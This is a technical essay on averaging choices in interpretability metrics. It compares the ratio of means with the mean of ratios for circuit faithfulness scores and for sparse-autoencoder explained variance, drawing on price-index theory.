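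In the terms used for other circuits, the full gap on a prompt is the intact model's logit difference, and the recovered gap is the circuit's logit difference. The ablation baseline is set to zero, as if a model without the circuit gave both names equal logits. The team averaged the logit differences before dividing, so 87% is a ratio of means.

### The reviewer's question

A reviewer questioned this order of averaging. The team replied that the order made no difference because the mean is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits.

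A researcher can subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's on each prompt and then average, or average each logit and then subtract, and get the same result. But a percentage also requires dividing by the model's logit difference, which changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. The scores are 2 and 0.5, so the mean of ratios is 1.25, which puts the circuit a quarter above the model. The ratio of means is 4/5 = 0.8, which puts it a fifth below. The two differ because, if d is the model's logit difference, the average of 1/d (0.625 here) is not 1 divided by the average of d (0.4).

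There is no limit to how far the ratio of means and the mean of ratios can differ. If a model's logit difference is 1 on 1,001 prompts and −1 on another 999, and a circuit's logit difference is 1 on all 2,000, the full gaps add up to 2 and the recovered gaps add up to 2,000. The ratio of means is then 1,000, or 100,000%, while the mean of ratios is 0.1%. In this case the ratio of means is the absurd result. The IOI prompts don't carry this risk, because nearly all of their full gaps are positive.

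### Scores prompt by prompt

Miller and colleagues tested how much the difference mattered in practice. They mainly studied the design of ablation experiments, listing six choices a researcher has to make, such as whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. They found that seven earlier papers had each used a different combination. To study averaging, they stayed close to the original IOI experiment, keeping its mean ablation and separate treatment of each token position, and computed the score in both orders.

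The mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means. The scores also depended on the order of the names. The right answer comes first in half of the sentence patterns, called ABBA ("When Mary and John ..."), and second in the rest, called BABA ("When John and Mary ..."). The circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts, so any single figure for the whole dataset combines two different levels of performance.

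Scores on individual prompts varied much more. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this high can occur when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. If the circuit's logit difference is 3.1, roughly the IOI circuit's average, and the intact model's is 0.03, the circuit scores about 10,000%.

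The mean of ratios was higher than the ratio of means, so by the first relation the covariance of full gaps and scores must have been negative. Prompts on which the model only slightly favored the right name therefore had higher scores on balance. A few extreme prompts could produce a negative covariance on their own, so this pattern may not have held across the whole dataset.

Even without extreme prompts, ordinary variation in the model's logit difference, d, would make the two averages differ somewhat. Variengien later reported that the standard deviation of GPT-2 small's logit difference was around 30% of its mean. If the circuit's logit difference were independent of the model's across prompts, and few values of d were close to zero, the average of 1/d would exceed 1/mean(d) by a factor of about 1 + 0.3², or 1.09. A ratio of means of 87% would then correspond to a mean of ratios of about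 95%. Independence is an extreme assumption, because a good circuit should produce a larger logit difference when the model does, so the 95% is a rough indication of scale rather than an estimate.

The link that Wu and colleagues found between small full gaps and poor scores is more direct evidence. They measured it with ranks, which ignore how extreme the worst scores are, so a handful of outliers could not have produced it. The trend held up well for three tasks, including IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It also appeared when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so it was not just a side effect of fitting one circuit to many prompts.

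Their explanation is that when a model's preference becomes stronger, most of the change comes from its most important connections, while the minor connections contribute about as much as before. On a prompt with a small gap, the minor connections that the circuit omits therefore matter relatively more, which can raise or lower the score. The results from Miller and colleagues suggest that the net effect was to raise the IOI circuit's score.

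### Arguments for each order

Miller and colleagues regard the mean of ratios as the more natural metric. A circuit is a claim about how the model handles each prompt, and the per-prompt percentage tests that claim on each one. The ratio of means tests whether the circuit's total output is close to the model's, and it gives the most weight to the prompts on which the model has the strongest preference.

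The weighting is mild within the original IOI dataset, where the full gaps are fairly similar, but it would be stronger in a more varied set. Wang and colleagues also wrote prompts in which an extra sentence repeats the right name, to confuse the mechanism that detects duplicates. On these prompts, the model's average logit difference fell to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. If a researcher combined equal numbers of ordinary and confusing prompts, the ordinary ones would have 74% of the weight in the ratio of means. A circuit could score well while explaining little about the confusing prompts. The mean of ratios would give each half equal weight, but with so many negative gaps, and probably many near zero, it might well be too erratic to use.

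The main advantage of the ratio of means is that one unusual prompt barely changes it. Suppose the model's logit difference averages 3.56 over 100 prompts and the circuit scores exactly 87% on each, so both averages are 87%. If one prompt is replaced by another on which the model's logit difference is 0.03 and the circuit's is 3, the mean of ratios rises to 186%, while the ratio of means rises only to 88%. A published mean of ratios could therefore depend largely on whether the sample happened to include one or two such prompts, and another team drawing new prompts from the same templates might get a very different figure.

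Wu and colleagues also argue that the ratio of means matches how researchers find circuits. Automated methods usually estimate each connection's importance on every prompt, average the estimates and keep the connections with the largest averages. For gradient-based methods, this is equivalent to explaining the model's summed behaviour over all the prompts, which is also what the ratio of means compares. The argument also applies to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found it largely by hand, but they chose heads by each head's effect on the average logit difference.

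This is an argument for consistency, though, and would support the other average equally well if the search changed. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher could divide each prompt's contribution by its full gap before summing. The mean of ratios would then match the search more closely.

British statisticians faced a similar choice with the Retail Prices Index. According to Levell, they used Carli for some products and Dutot for others, because Carli is too sensitive to large changes in individual prices, while a single expensive product can dominate Dutot. The first problem is much greater for the IOI prompts, since no prompt's logit difference is large enough to dominate thousands of others. This favors reporting the ratio of means as the main figure for this dataset, alongside others.

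### Failures behind a good average

Miller and colleagues' more serious point, that errors in opposite directions can cancel, applies to both averages. They argue that an ideal circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and encourage researchers to report the worst case. They also found wide variation between prompts for a circuit that fills in Python documentation in a small four-layer model, so the problem isn't limited to IOI.

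The ratio of means and the mean of ratios can agree even when a circuit's scores vary widely. Suppose all the full gaps are equal and a circuit scores 0.2 on half of the prompts and 1.54 on the other half. The covariance is zero, so both averages are exactly 0.87, although the circuit is not close to 87% on any prompt. The geometric mean is 0.55, and by the second relation a difference this large is a sign of high variance. This check doesn't work for the IOI circuit, because some of its scores are negative and the geometric mean requires positive ones.

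Results in the original IOI study already suggested that the average was not enough. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by the average alone it was the better explanation. But when the team ablated further heads in both the model and the simpler circuit, the model often performed much better because it had backup heads that the circuit lacked. To catch this, they proposed a separate criterion, completeness, which requires a circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts of both are removed.

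Variengien also ran a stricter test that preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads. The circuit then recovered 22% of the original logit difference, with a spread of 64 percentage points. He still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

A good average can also conceal that the model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed equal numbers of examples from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on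 addition, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. A reader could not tell from those two scores that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

The same study found large differences within single tasks. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On an equal mixture of the two, with equal full gaps, it would score 0.60 by either average. It would then look mediocre, although it is very good on one kind of question and poor on the other. The study also compared 136 pairs of task variants in three models, with one circuit found on each variant. Both circuits carried over to the other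 variant in only 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

These results support reporting a score for each recognizable group of prompts, such as ABBA and BABA, next to the overall score. Each group is large enough to use a ratio of means, so the group scores reveal systematic failures without relying on noisy scores for single prompts. This works only for groups the researcher has thought to separate.

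### Circuit papers in 2025 and 2026

Circuit researchers have mostly stayed with the ratio of means. An influential version appears in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which compared automated methods for finding circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Some tasks used logit differences and others used probability differences, so the results were normalized to make them comparable. The score uses the standard faithfulness formula, and its baseline is the model's performance on altered prompts that call for a different answer. Each figure in the formula is for a whole task, so the averaging comes before the division.

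*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* takes its formula from Hanna and colleagues and from the MIB benchmark. Arora and colleagues also use a ratio of means within each task. Wu and colleagues are unusual in explicitly defending the choice.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) still used the mean of ratios in *The Validation Gap*, a study of how four small language models detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. They computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. For each sentence template, they searched for the smallest set of connections that scored between 99% and 101%. These sets contained 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They used only pairs of prompts for which the model had called the flawed solution invalid and the correct one valid. This selection should eliminate negative full gaps and many of the smallest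 ones, which makes the mean of ratios much safer than it was for the IOI prompts.

Even so, the choice of average can decide whether a circuit meets a target range two percentage points wide. Suppose the full gaps have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between them is −0.5. By the first relation, the two averages then differ by 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 points. A circuit with a mean of ratios of exactly 100% would have a ratio of means of 98.5% and miss the target, so the search would continue and might settle on a different set of connections.

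*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem by not dividing. For each prompt, it checks whether the model and the circuit choose the same answer from a fixed list. Every prompt counts as a match or a mismatch, so no prompt can score 10,000%. But a circuit with a barely positive logit difference counts the same as one that reproduces the model's preference exactly.

The paper measures agreement with the model's choice rather than with the right answer, and reports it separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the IOI task, a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.3% of prompts and on none of the other 0.7%, where the model chooses the wrong name.

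## Two definitions of explained variance for sparse autoencoders

Circuit researchers mostly sum over prompts before they divide. Researchers who score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done both that and the reverse, dividing before they average, and have called both results "explained variance". In 2025, a comparison that mixed the two produced a striking result that its author had to withdraw.

Explained variance is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and the disagreement is over how to compute FVU. For each token, let e = ‖x − x̂‖² be the squared error of the reconstruction, and let d = ‖x − x̄‖² be the squared distance between the activation and the average activation. This d is the token's full gap. Over N tokens,

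pooled FVU = (e₁ + … + e_N) / (d₁ + … + d_N)

per-token FVU = (e₁/d₁ + … + e_N/d_N) / N

The pooled version is a ratio of means, and the per-token version is a mean of ratios. The per-token version counts every token equally, while pooling weights each token by d, so a token ten times as far from the average as another counts a hundred times as much.

A rarer version averages over the activation's dimensions, meaning the separate numbers in the list:

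per-dimension FVU = (E₁/V₁ + … + E_D/V_D) / D

Here Vⱼ is the variance of dimension j across tokens and Eⱼ is its average squared error. This version weights each dimension equally. Weighting the same ratios by Vⱼ would give the pooled FVU again.

Rotating the activation space can change the per-dimension version but not the pooled and per-token versions, which use only the lengths of vectors. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the SAE makes uncorrelated errors on them with mean squared errors of 1 and 0.5. The per-dimension FVU is the average of 0.01 and 0.5, or 0.255. After a 45-degree rotation, both dimensions have a variance of 50.5 and a mean squared error of 0.75, so the per-dimension FVU drops to 0.015, although the SAE's output is the same apart from the rotation. The pooled FVU is 0.015 before and after the rotation.

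### The withdrawn clustering result

The mix-up occurred in an experiment by Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research. SAEs explain most of the variance in activations, and Heimersheim wanted to know whether this is evidence that activations are sums of a few dictionary entries. It would be weak evidence if a cruder method explained as much variance, so Heimersheim tried K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the center of its group. The activations came from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and the number of clusters, about 4,000 or 16,000, matched the SAEs' dictionary sizes. The SAEs' scores came from Neuronpedia, which publishes results from SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues.

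Heimersheim computed the pooled version of explained variance for clustering, but SAEBench used the per-token version for SAEs, as did SAELens, a software library for SAEs. In that comparison, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance with one center per token, and only SAEs that used more than 100 dictionary entries per token matched it. When both were scored with the pooled version, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance and SAEs often explained more than 90%. Heimersheim replaced the original claim and now considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

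Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the average activation when computing d. Correcting this lowered the clustering scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, for example from 80.4% to 72.0% in layer 4 with the smaller number of clusters. The corrected scores in Heimersheim's log already run from 72% to 87%, so the missing average seems to explain the whole drop. The change of definition, which Heimersheim called the major correction of the two, must then have affected the SAEs' scores instead.

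The per-token formula is easy to miss in code. According to Heimersheim, the software summed squared errors over the numbers in each activation, divided by the corresponding sum for d, and only then averaged over tokens. Another researcher reading the code saw separate sums in the numerator and denominator and took the formula for the pooled one.

### Why the two versions often agree on rankings

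Heimersheim then computed both versions for a range of SAEs and found them roughly proportional, with a factor that differed between layers 3 and 4. Heimersheim concluded that using the per-token version to compare SAEs makes little difference as long as everyone uses it consistently, and suggested that this is because the weights should affect only noise and overall scale if an SAE does not perform systematically better or worse on tokens close to the average.

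That explanation is incomplete. By the covariance relation, if e/d is uncorrelated with d, the two versions are equal, so the factor would be 1 in every layer. The versions would be proportional, with a separate factor for each layer, if all the SAEs in a layer had relatively large errors on the same tokens. If one SAE's squared error is twice another's on every token, both versions double, and the ratio between the versions depends only on the layer and its pattern of errors across tokens.

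*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* provides some evidence for this condition. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear projection of the activation accurately predicts the size of an SAE's error on it, and that the errors of large SAEs on individual tokens are predictable from those of smaller ones. This makes Heimersheim's proportionality plausible for SAEs that differ mainly in size.

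It may fail for SAEs that handle long activations differently. A standard SAE selects dictionary entries by a score that grows with the activation's length, while *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses the cosine of the angle between activation and entry, which ignores length. Features in the standard dictionary with no counterpart in the cosine dictionary fired 22 times more on the longest quarter of activations than on the shortest, compared with 4.7 times for the cosine SAE. On the long activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times the length of the input, and the cosine SAE's were 0.55 times. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as its input has a squared error at least 72 times the input's squared length. The pooled version gives tokens with long activations the most weight, so it could easily rank these two designs differently from the per-token version.

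### Bug or alternative definition

One reader told Heimersheim that the per-token formula was probably a bug, because it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can easily be zero or close to zero. Heimersheim also found the formula less principled and could not think of a natural quantity it corresponds to. But Heimersheim replied that people seemed to treat the two formulas as alternative definitions that a researcher has to choose between.

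The per-token FVU is the fraction of the total squared length that the SAE misses after a researcher rescales every x − x̄ to length 1 and its error by the same factor. This total is not a variance, because the rescaled vectors generally no longer average to zero. The critic is therefore right about the name. A reader who sees "explained variance" will expect the pooled version, which matches the usual statistical definition.

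Small denominators are probably a less serious problem here than for circuits. A logit difference is a single number and can easily be close to zero. In Pythia-70M, d is a sum of 512 squares, so it is close to zero only if all of them are small. Few tokens should come that close to the average, so per-token scores in the tens of thousands of percent are unlikely to be common. The formula is usable as a score that treats tokens equally, but it needs a different name.

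### One large token

The pooled version has the opposite weakness, because a single token can determine the score. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and d is 1 on 99 of them. The remaining token is about 30 times as far from the average, with d = 901, so d totals 1,000 over the text. One SAE copies the large token almost perfectly but misses 40% on each ordinary token. Another misses 10% on every token.

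| | Good on the large token | Equally good on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the large token | 0.9 | 90.1 |
| Squared error on the other 99 tokens | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Pooled explained variance | 96% | 90% |
| Per-token explained variance | 60% | 90% |

The pooled version ranks the first SAE higher, although its error is four times as large on 99 of the 100 tokens. If the researcher drops the large token and keeps x̄ the same, the pooled scores become 60% for the first SAE and 90% for the second.

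Real language models have tokens like this. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that a few tokens, including the first token of every sample, have activations 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's. In Qwen3-8B, some samples have a second such token from the middle layers on. In one of the two text collections studied, it is usually a digit. These "massive activations" are also concentrated in a few dimensions. The pooled version does not limit the influence of any one token or dimension. The per-token version limits it for tokens and the per-dimension version limits it for dimensions, which is the best argument for the per-dimension version even though it depends on the choice of axes.

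Massive activations also produced the dominant direction that made the 99.96% score in Qwen-2.5-7B misleading. Delisle and Tan checked how much of this came from the first token by leaving it out. The dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, perhaps because other tokens have massive activations too, as they do in Qwen3-8B. Dropping the first token therefore works well for only some models.

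Massive activations raise the pooled score if the SAE reconstructs them well and lower it if the SAE reconstructs them badly. They lowered it in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, where fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. The study therefore excluded every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median, after discarding the special token that some models place at the start of a text. This removed at most 0.9% of tokens in any of five models and changed explained variance by less than 0.03 in all but Qwen3-8B. The exact cutoff made little difference because the massive activations were so much longer than the rest.

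### Released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also tested SAEs that other groups had released. They divided the FVU outside the dominant direction by the total pooled FVU. A ratio near 1 means the total is a fairly good measure of how well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation.

| Released SAEs | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
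| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

Much of the variation comes from how each group prepared the activations. OpenAI's SAEs center each token's activation and rescale it to a standard size before encoding. The ratio for one of these SAEs is 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the raw ones. Rescaling gives tokens roughly equal weight even in the pooled formula, so it has much the same effect as switching to the per-token version.

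The makers of Qwen Scope removed extremely long activations before training but did not publish their cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations in the layers they tested and lowered the ratios there from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The high ratio for all tokens thus comes from scoring these SAEs on activations that their makers had left out of training.

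Including or excluding massive activations can reverse a ranking of SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained some SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on whitened activations, which are rescaled to make the variances of different directions more equal. Compared with standard SAEs, these had 2.4 times the total error but 39.4% less error outside the dominant direction. The standard SAEs therefore have the higher pooled score, but the whitened ones score higher when the dominant direction is excluded.

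The problem also occurs in image models. In DINOv2-base, SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 but an FVU of 0.343 outside the dominant direction.

The per-token version would catch the problem when a few tokens produce the dominant direction, but not if the direction were large in every token, because it would then dominate each token's d. Reporting the error outside the direction separately, as Delisle and Tan do, works in both cases.

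### What software and papers report

SAEBench's choice of formula matters because many researchers use the benchmark. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. After finding the per-token formula, Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about replacing it or offering both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens. The package page for version 0.6.0, *SAE Bench*, does not define explained variance. It offers a frozen branch of the code that reproduces the original paper's results, while the main branch changes as libraries such as SAELens are updated. Anyone comparing a new SAE with published SAEBench scores should therefore check the formula in the code that produced each number.

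Loss recovered is also computed in both ways. The AI Safety Foundation's *reconstruction score*, part of another SAE library, divides item by item and then averages, so it is a mean of ratios. Its documentation gives an example of three items with identical losses: 2 for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction and 5 with zero ablation. Both formulas give 0.667 here, so a user would not notice from the example that they can differ.

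Most recent papers that give a formula for explained variance pool, but not all in the same way. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the errors, summed over dimensions, by the summed variance of the activations. Taking the variance of the errors removes their average, so an SAE that missed every activation by the same amount in the same direction would get a perfect score. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* divides by the activations' total squared length without subtracting the average activation, as Heimersheim did at first. A score of 0 then means the SAE does no better than outputting zeros, and scores are higher than under the usual definition.

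*FineScope* (2025) uses FVU as a training loss to make errors comparable across layers. It computes the average activation and the total variance separately for each training batch. The loss is therefore a ratio of means within a batch, but training on many batches in effect averages the ratios. An ordinary token has less influence when its batch contains a massive activation, because the denominator is larger.

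*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes explained variance as the share of the activations' variance that an SAE recovers, but gives no formula. Standard SAEs in Pythia-1.4B scored 0.823 to 0.902, depending on how many dictionary entries they could use, and the paper's new SAEs scored 0.780 to 0.864. The differences are about 4 percentage points, no more than Heimersheim's scores changed when the average was subtracted. They are meaningful within the paper, which uses the same measure for both kinds of SAE, but readers could not safely compare these scores with scores from elsewhere.

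The new SAEs nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better. When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the clean activations, the new SAEs gave the lower loss at every setting. At the most generous setting, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

A high score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They compared a trained SAE with one given the correct features, allowing each only five active entries on average. The trained SAE learned mixtures of features, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the SAE with the correct features. The pooled denominator is the same for both, so the trained SAE left 44% less variance unexplained.

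## Whether rescaling one dataset or model should change the average

Within one layer of one model, every token's squared error is in the same unit, so a pooled score at least adds comparable quantities. Across layers, datasets and models, the units often differ, and some are arbitrary. The economists' commensurability test requires that changing the units of one item leave the average unchanged. Of the three averages, only the ratio of means fails it.

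### The test and an example

Let A(d; a) be an average computed from a list of full gaps d and a list of recovered gaps a. The test requires

A(k₁d₁, …, kₙdₙ; k₁a₁, …, kₙaₙ) = A(d₁, …, dₙ; a₁, …, aₙ)

for any positive factors k₁, …, kₙ. Both gaps of an item have the same factor because they share a unit. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, trace the idea to Jevons in 1884 and to the Dutch economist Pierson, who in 1896 criticized several formulas for failing the test.

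The mean of ratios and the geometric mean pass because they depend only on the scores a/d, where the factors cancel. The ratio of means gives item i a weight proportional to kᵢdᵢ, so a large factor pulls the average towards that item's score and a tiny one all but removes the item. By choosing the factors, a researcher could put the ratio of means anywhere between the lowest and highest scores. (Moving the ablation baseline is a different kind of change, since it adds the same amount to both gaps instead of multiplying them.)

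Suppose method X recovers 9 of a full gap of 10 on one item and 1 of 2 on another, while method Y recovers 8 of 10 and 1.8 of 2. Changing the second item's unit then multiplies both its recovered gap and its full gap by ten.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, original units | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Ratio of means, second item × 10 | 0.633 | 0.867 |
| Mean of ratios, either way | 0.70 | 0.85 |
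| Geometric mean, either way | 0.67 | 0.85 |

In the original units, X recovers 1 more than Y on the first item and 0.8 less on the second, so X has the higher total. Multiplying the second item's scores by any factor above 1.25 reverses the ranking, although neither method has changed.

### Which items share a unit

One model's losses on different prompts share a unit, the nat per token, where a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. Switching to bits multiplies every gap by the same factor, 1.44, so the ratio of means does not change.

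Comparisons between models are harder because models split text into tokens differently, so a nat per token is not quite the same quantity in Gemma-7B as in Pythia-2.8B. Converting to nats per character would multiply each model's gaps by its own number of tokens per character, which would change the models' relative weights.

Logit differences have a unit too, since the difference between two answers' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. But halving all of a model's logits would halve these differences without changing which answer it prefers. The scale is therefore arbitrary if a researcher only wants to explain the model's choices, though it is meaningful for explaining its confidence. Hanna and colleagues used logit differences for some tasks and probability differences for others, and these two measures have no common unit.

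The scale of activations is the most arbitrary. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so two activations with the same direction but different lengths affect the model in almost the same way, as *Size Doesn't Matter* points out. But a standard SAE takes the activation as input before this rescaling, and its squared error depends on the full length.

### How much scales differ

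Differences in activation length are large enough to matter. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured how much the length of residual-stream activations grows with depth in three language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 32 transcoders in a diffusion model, a type of network mostly used to generate images. Transcoders are relatives of the SAE that predict a component's output from its input. Pooled explained variance uses squared lengths, so the ratio of two weights is roughly the square of the ratio of the corresponding lengths.

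| | Difference in length | Approximate difference in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, across layers | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-2 small, across layers | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, across layers | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| Diffusion model, across transcoders | 13 times | 170 times |

The factor of ten that reversed the ranking of X and Y is thus well within the range for layers of a single model.

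Raw errors can exaggerate differences in scale between models. In *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026), the SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.03 on Pythia-410M and 1.58 on Gemma-2-2B, about 50 times as much. They left 0.8% of the variance unexplained in Pythia and 13% in Gemma, which accounts for a factor of about 16. The difference in scale accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 3. *fmxcoders* sensibly reports squared error in each model's own units and uses explained variance to compare models.

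Scale also affects what an SAE learns. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* found that activation lengths differed across the layers of GPT-2 small, and that the same sparsity setting produced very different sparsity from layer to layer. The standard training objective, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, explains this. If every activation becomes c times as long, the SAE can keep the same relative error by making h c times as large. The error term then grows by a factor of c² and the penalty only by c, which is equivalent to dividing λ by c. On activations four times as long, the penalty is in effect a quarter as strong, so the SAE will tend to use more dictionary entries and explain more variance. An average that passes the commensurability test cannot correct for this, because the item scores have changed.

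### The exception for similar goods

Diewert makes an exception for nearly identical products, which share a natural unit. Changing that unit multiplies every price by the same number, so the test only requires A(kd; ka) = A(d; a), which the ratio of means satisfies. Tokens in one layer are a reasonable counterpart to such products. But Diewert warns that product groups in practice can contain thousands of quite different items with arbitrary units, for which the full test is important.

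The ratio of means may not weight items sensibly even when they share a unit. One of Diewert's examples uses four kinds of British landline calls, all priced per minute. The ratio of means, called the Dutot index, fell from 1 in 2010 to 0.885 in 2017. Rescaling each kind's prices so that its 2010 price is 1 makes the index rise to 1.036 over the same period.

The discrepancy comes mainly from calls to mobile phones. In 2010 these cost about 15p a minute, compared with 1.4p for ordinary domestic calls, so they had 54% of the weight in the original index. Their price then fell by 41%. Ordinary domestic calls had only 5% of the weight, although they brought in 32% of the revenue. Even though all calls are measured in minutes, the price per minute is a poor guide to how much each kind of call matters.

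The same difficulty arises with the MLP outputs in Gemma-7B, where layer 27 had nearly all the weight. The gaps for all layers are in nats per token of the same model's loss, so the commensurability test gives no reason to rescale them. A researcher who thinks layer 27 has too much weight has to argue that the other layers matter more than their effect on the loss suggests.

### Weights as conversion factors

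Diewert and Shimizu also question whether a formula that fails the strict test really depends on the choice of units. They discuss the Lowe index, which compares the cost of a fixed basket of goods at two dates:

Lowe = (p¹₁q₁ + … + p¹ₙqₙ) / (p⁰₁q₁ + … + p⁰ₙqₙ),

where q is the list of quantities in the basket. Suppose a statistician starts pricing flour by the 10 kg sack instead of the kilogram. Both flour prices become ten times as high, and if the quantity stays the same, the index changes. But the statistician would naturally count sacks instead of kilograms too, which divides the quantity by ten and leaves the index as it was. Diewert and Shimizu conclude that the Lowe index does pass if the weights may change sensibly along with the units. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swamy, who rejected the usual test in 1974 on the grounds that a formula with the right conversion constants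 can have any form.

The same repair works for fidelity scores. A weighted ratio of means is

(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ),

where the weights convert the items to a common scale. If one item's gaps become ten times as large, its weight becomes a tenth as large and the average stays the same. The plain ratio of means sets every weight to 1, which amounts to assuming that a unit on one item is worth a unit on every other. That is reasonable for tokens in one layer and hard to defend for squared errors in different models.

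This weakens the case for the geometric mean, because the theorem that singled it out relied on the strict commensurability test to exclude the ratio of means. With fixed weights that adjust to the units, a ratio of means passes both the looser version of that test and the circularity test.

An obvious choice of weight is 1/d, which normalizes every item to a full gap of 1. The weighted ratio of means then becomes

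(a₁/d₁ + … + aₙ/dₙ) / (1 + … + 1) = (f₁ + … + fₙ) / n,

which is the mean of ratios. For the same reason, setting every 2010 call price to 1 turned the Dutot index into the Carli index. A researcher who normalizes each dataset or model before pooling is therefore taking a mean of ratios over datasets or models, whatever the code calls it.

Keeping those weights fixed also solves the earlier chaining problem with a sparse autoencoder and a circuit inside it. Let a be the gap the autoencoder recovers and b the gap the circuit recovers. With weights of 1/d from the intact model at both steps, the autoencoder's score is the average of a/d, and the circuit's score relative to the autoencoder is the average of b/d divided by the average of a/d. Their product is the average of b/d, the circuit's direct score. The ordinary mean of ratios fails because it switches to weights of 1/a at the second step.

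### Normalizing layers, and the crosscoder question

Researchers usually normalize by a whole layer's typical size instead of each token's gap. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) divides every activation by the root mean square length for its SAE, to make results comparable across SAEs. This puts the raw errors on a similar scale but leaves each SAE's FVU unchanged, because the error and the variance shrink by the same factor. DifFRACT goes further and divides each transcoder's error by the variance of its output. It does not adjust for variation across the four steps of each block, where scales differed by at most a factor of about 2.

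A single scaling factor per layer or model cannot even out differences in activation length between tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) rescaled activations globally, but a Qwen model still had activations up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token. The study therefore excluded activations more than twice the median length from the training loss.

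Reporting errors on their original scale can also bring back a weighting that training removed. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) normalizes each layer during training so that layers with large activations do not dominate, but it reports squared errors on the original scale. Averaging those errors over layers would again give the most weight to the layers with the largest activations.

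The problem is hardest to avoid with crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reads several layers at once and reconstructs them all from a single list of features. Its training loss sums the layers' squared errors. Before training one on all 18 layers of a language model, Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer separately so that each would contribute comparably to the loss.

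In an online discussion, a researcher who scored crosscoders by averaging each layer's FVU asked whether it would be better to concatenate the layers' activations into one long vector and compute a single FVU. The squared length of that vector is the sum of the layers' squared lengths, so the single FVU would be a ratio of means over layers. Another researcher advised against concatenating because the layers might have very different norms and variances. They recommended scoring each layer separately, then averaging the scores if they were similar and reporting them individually if not.

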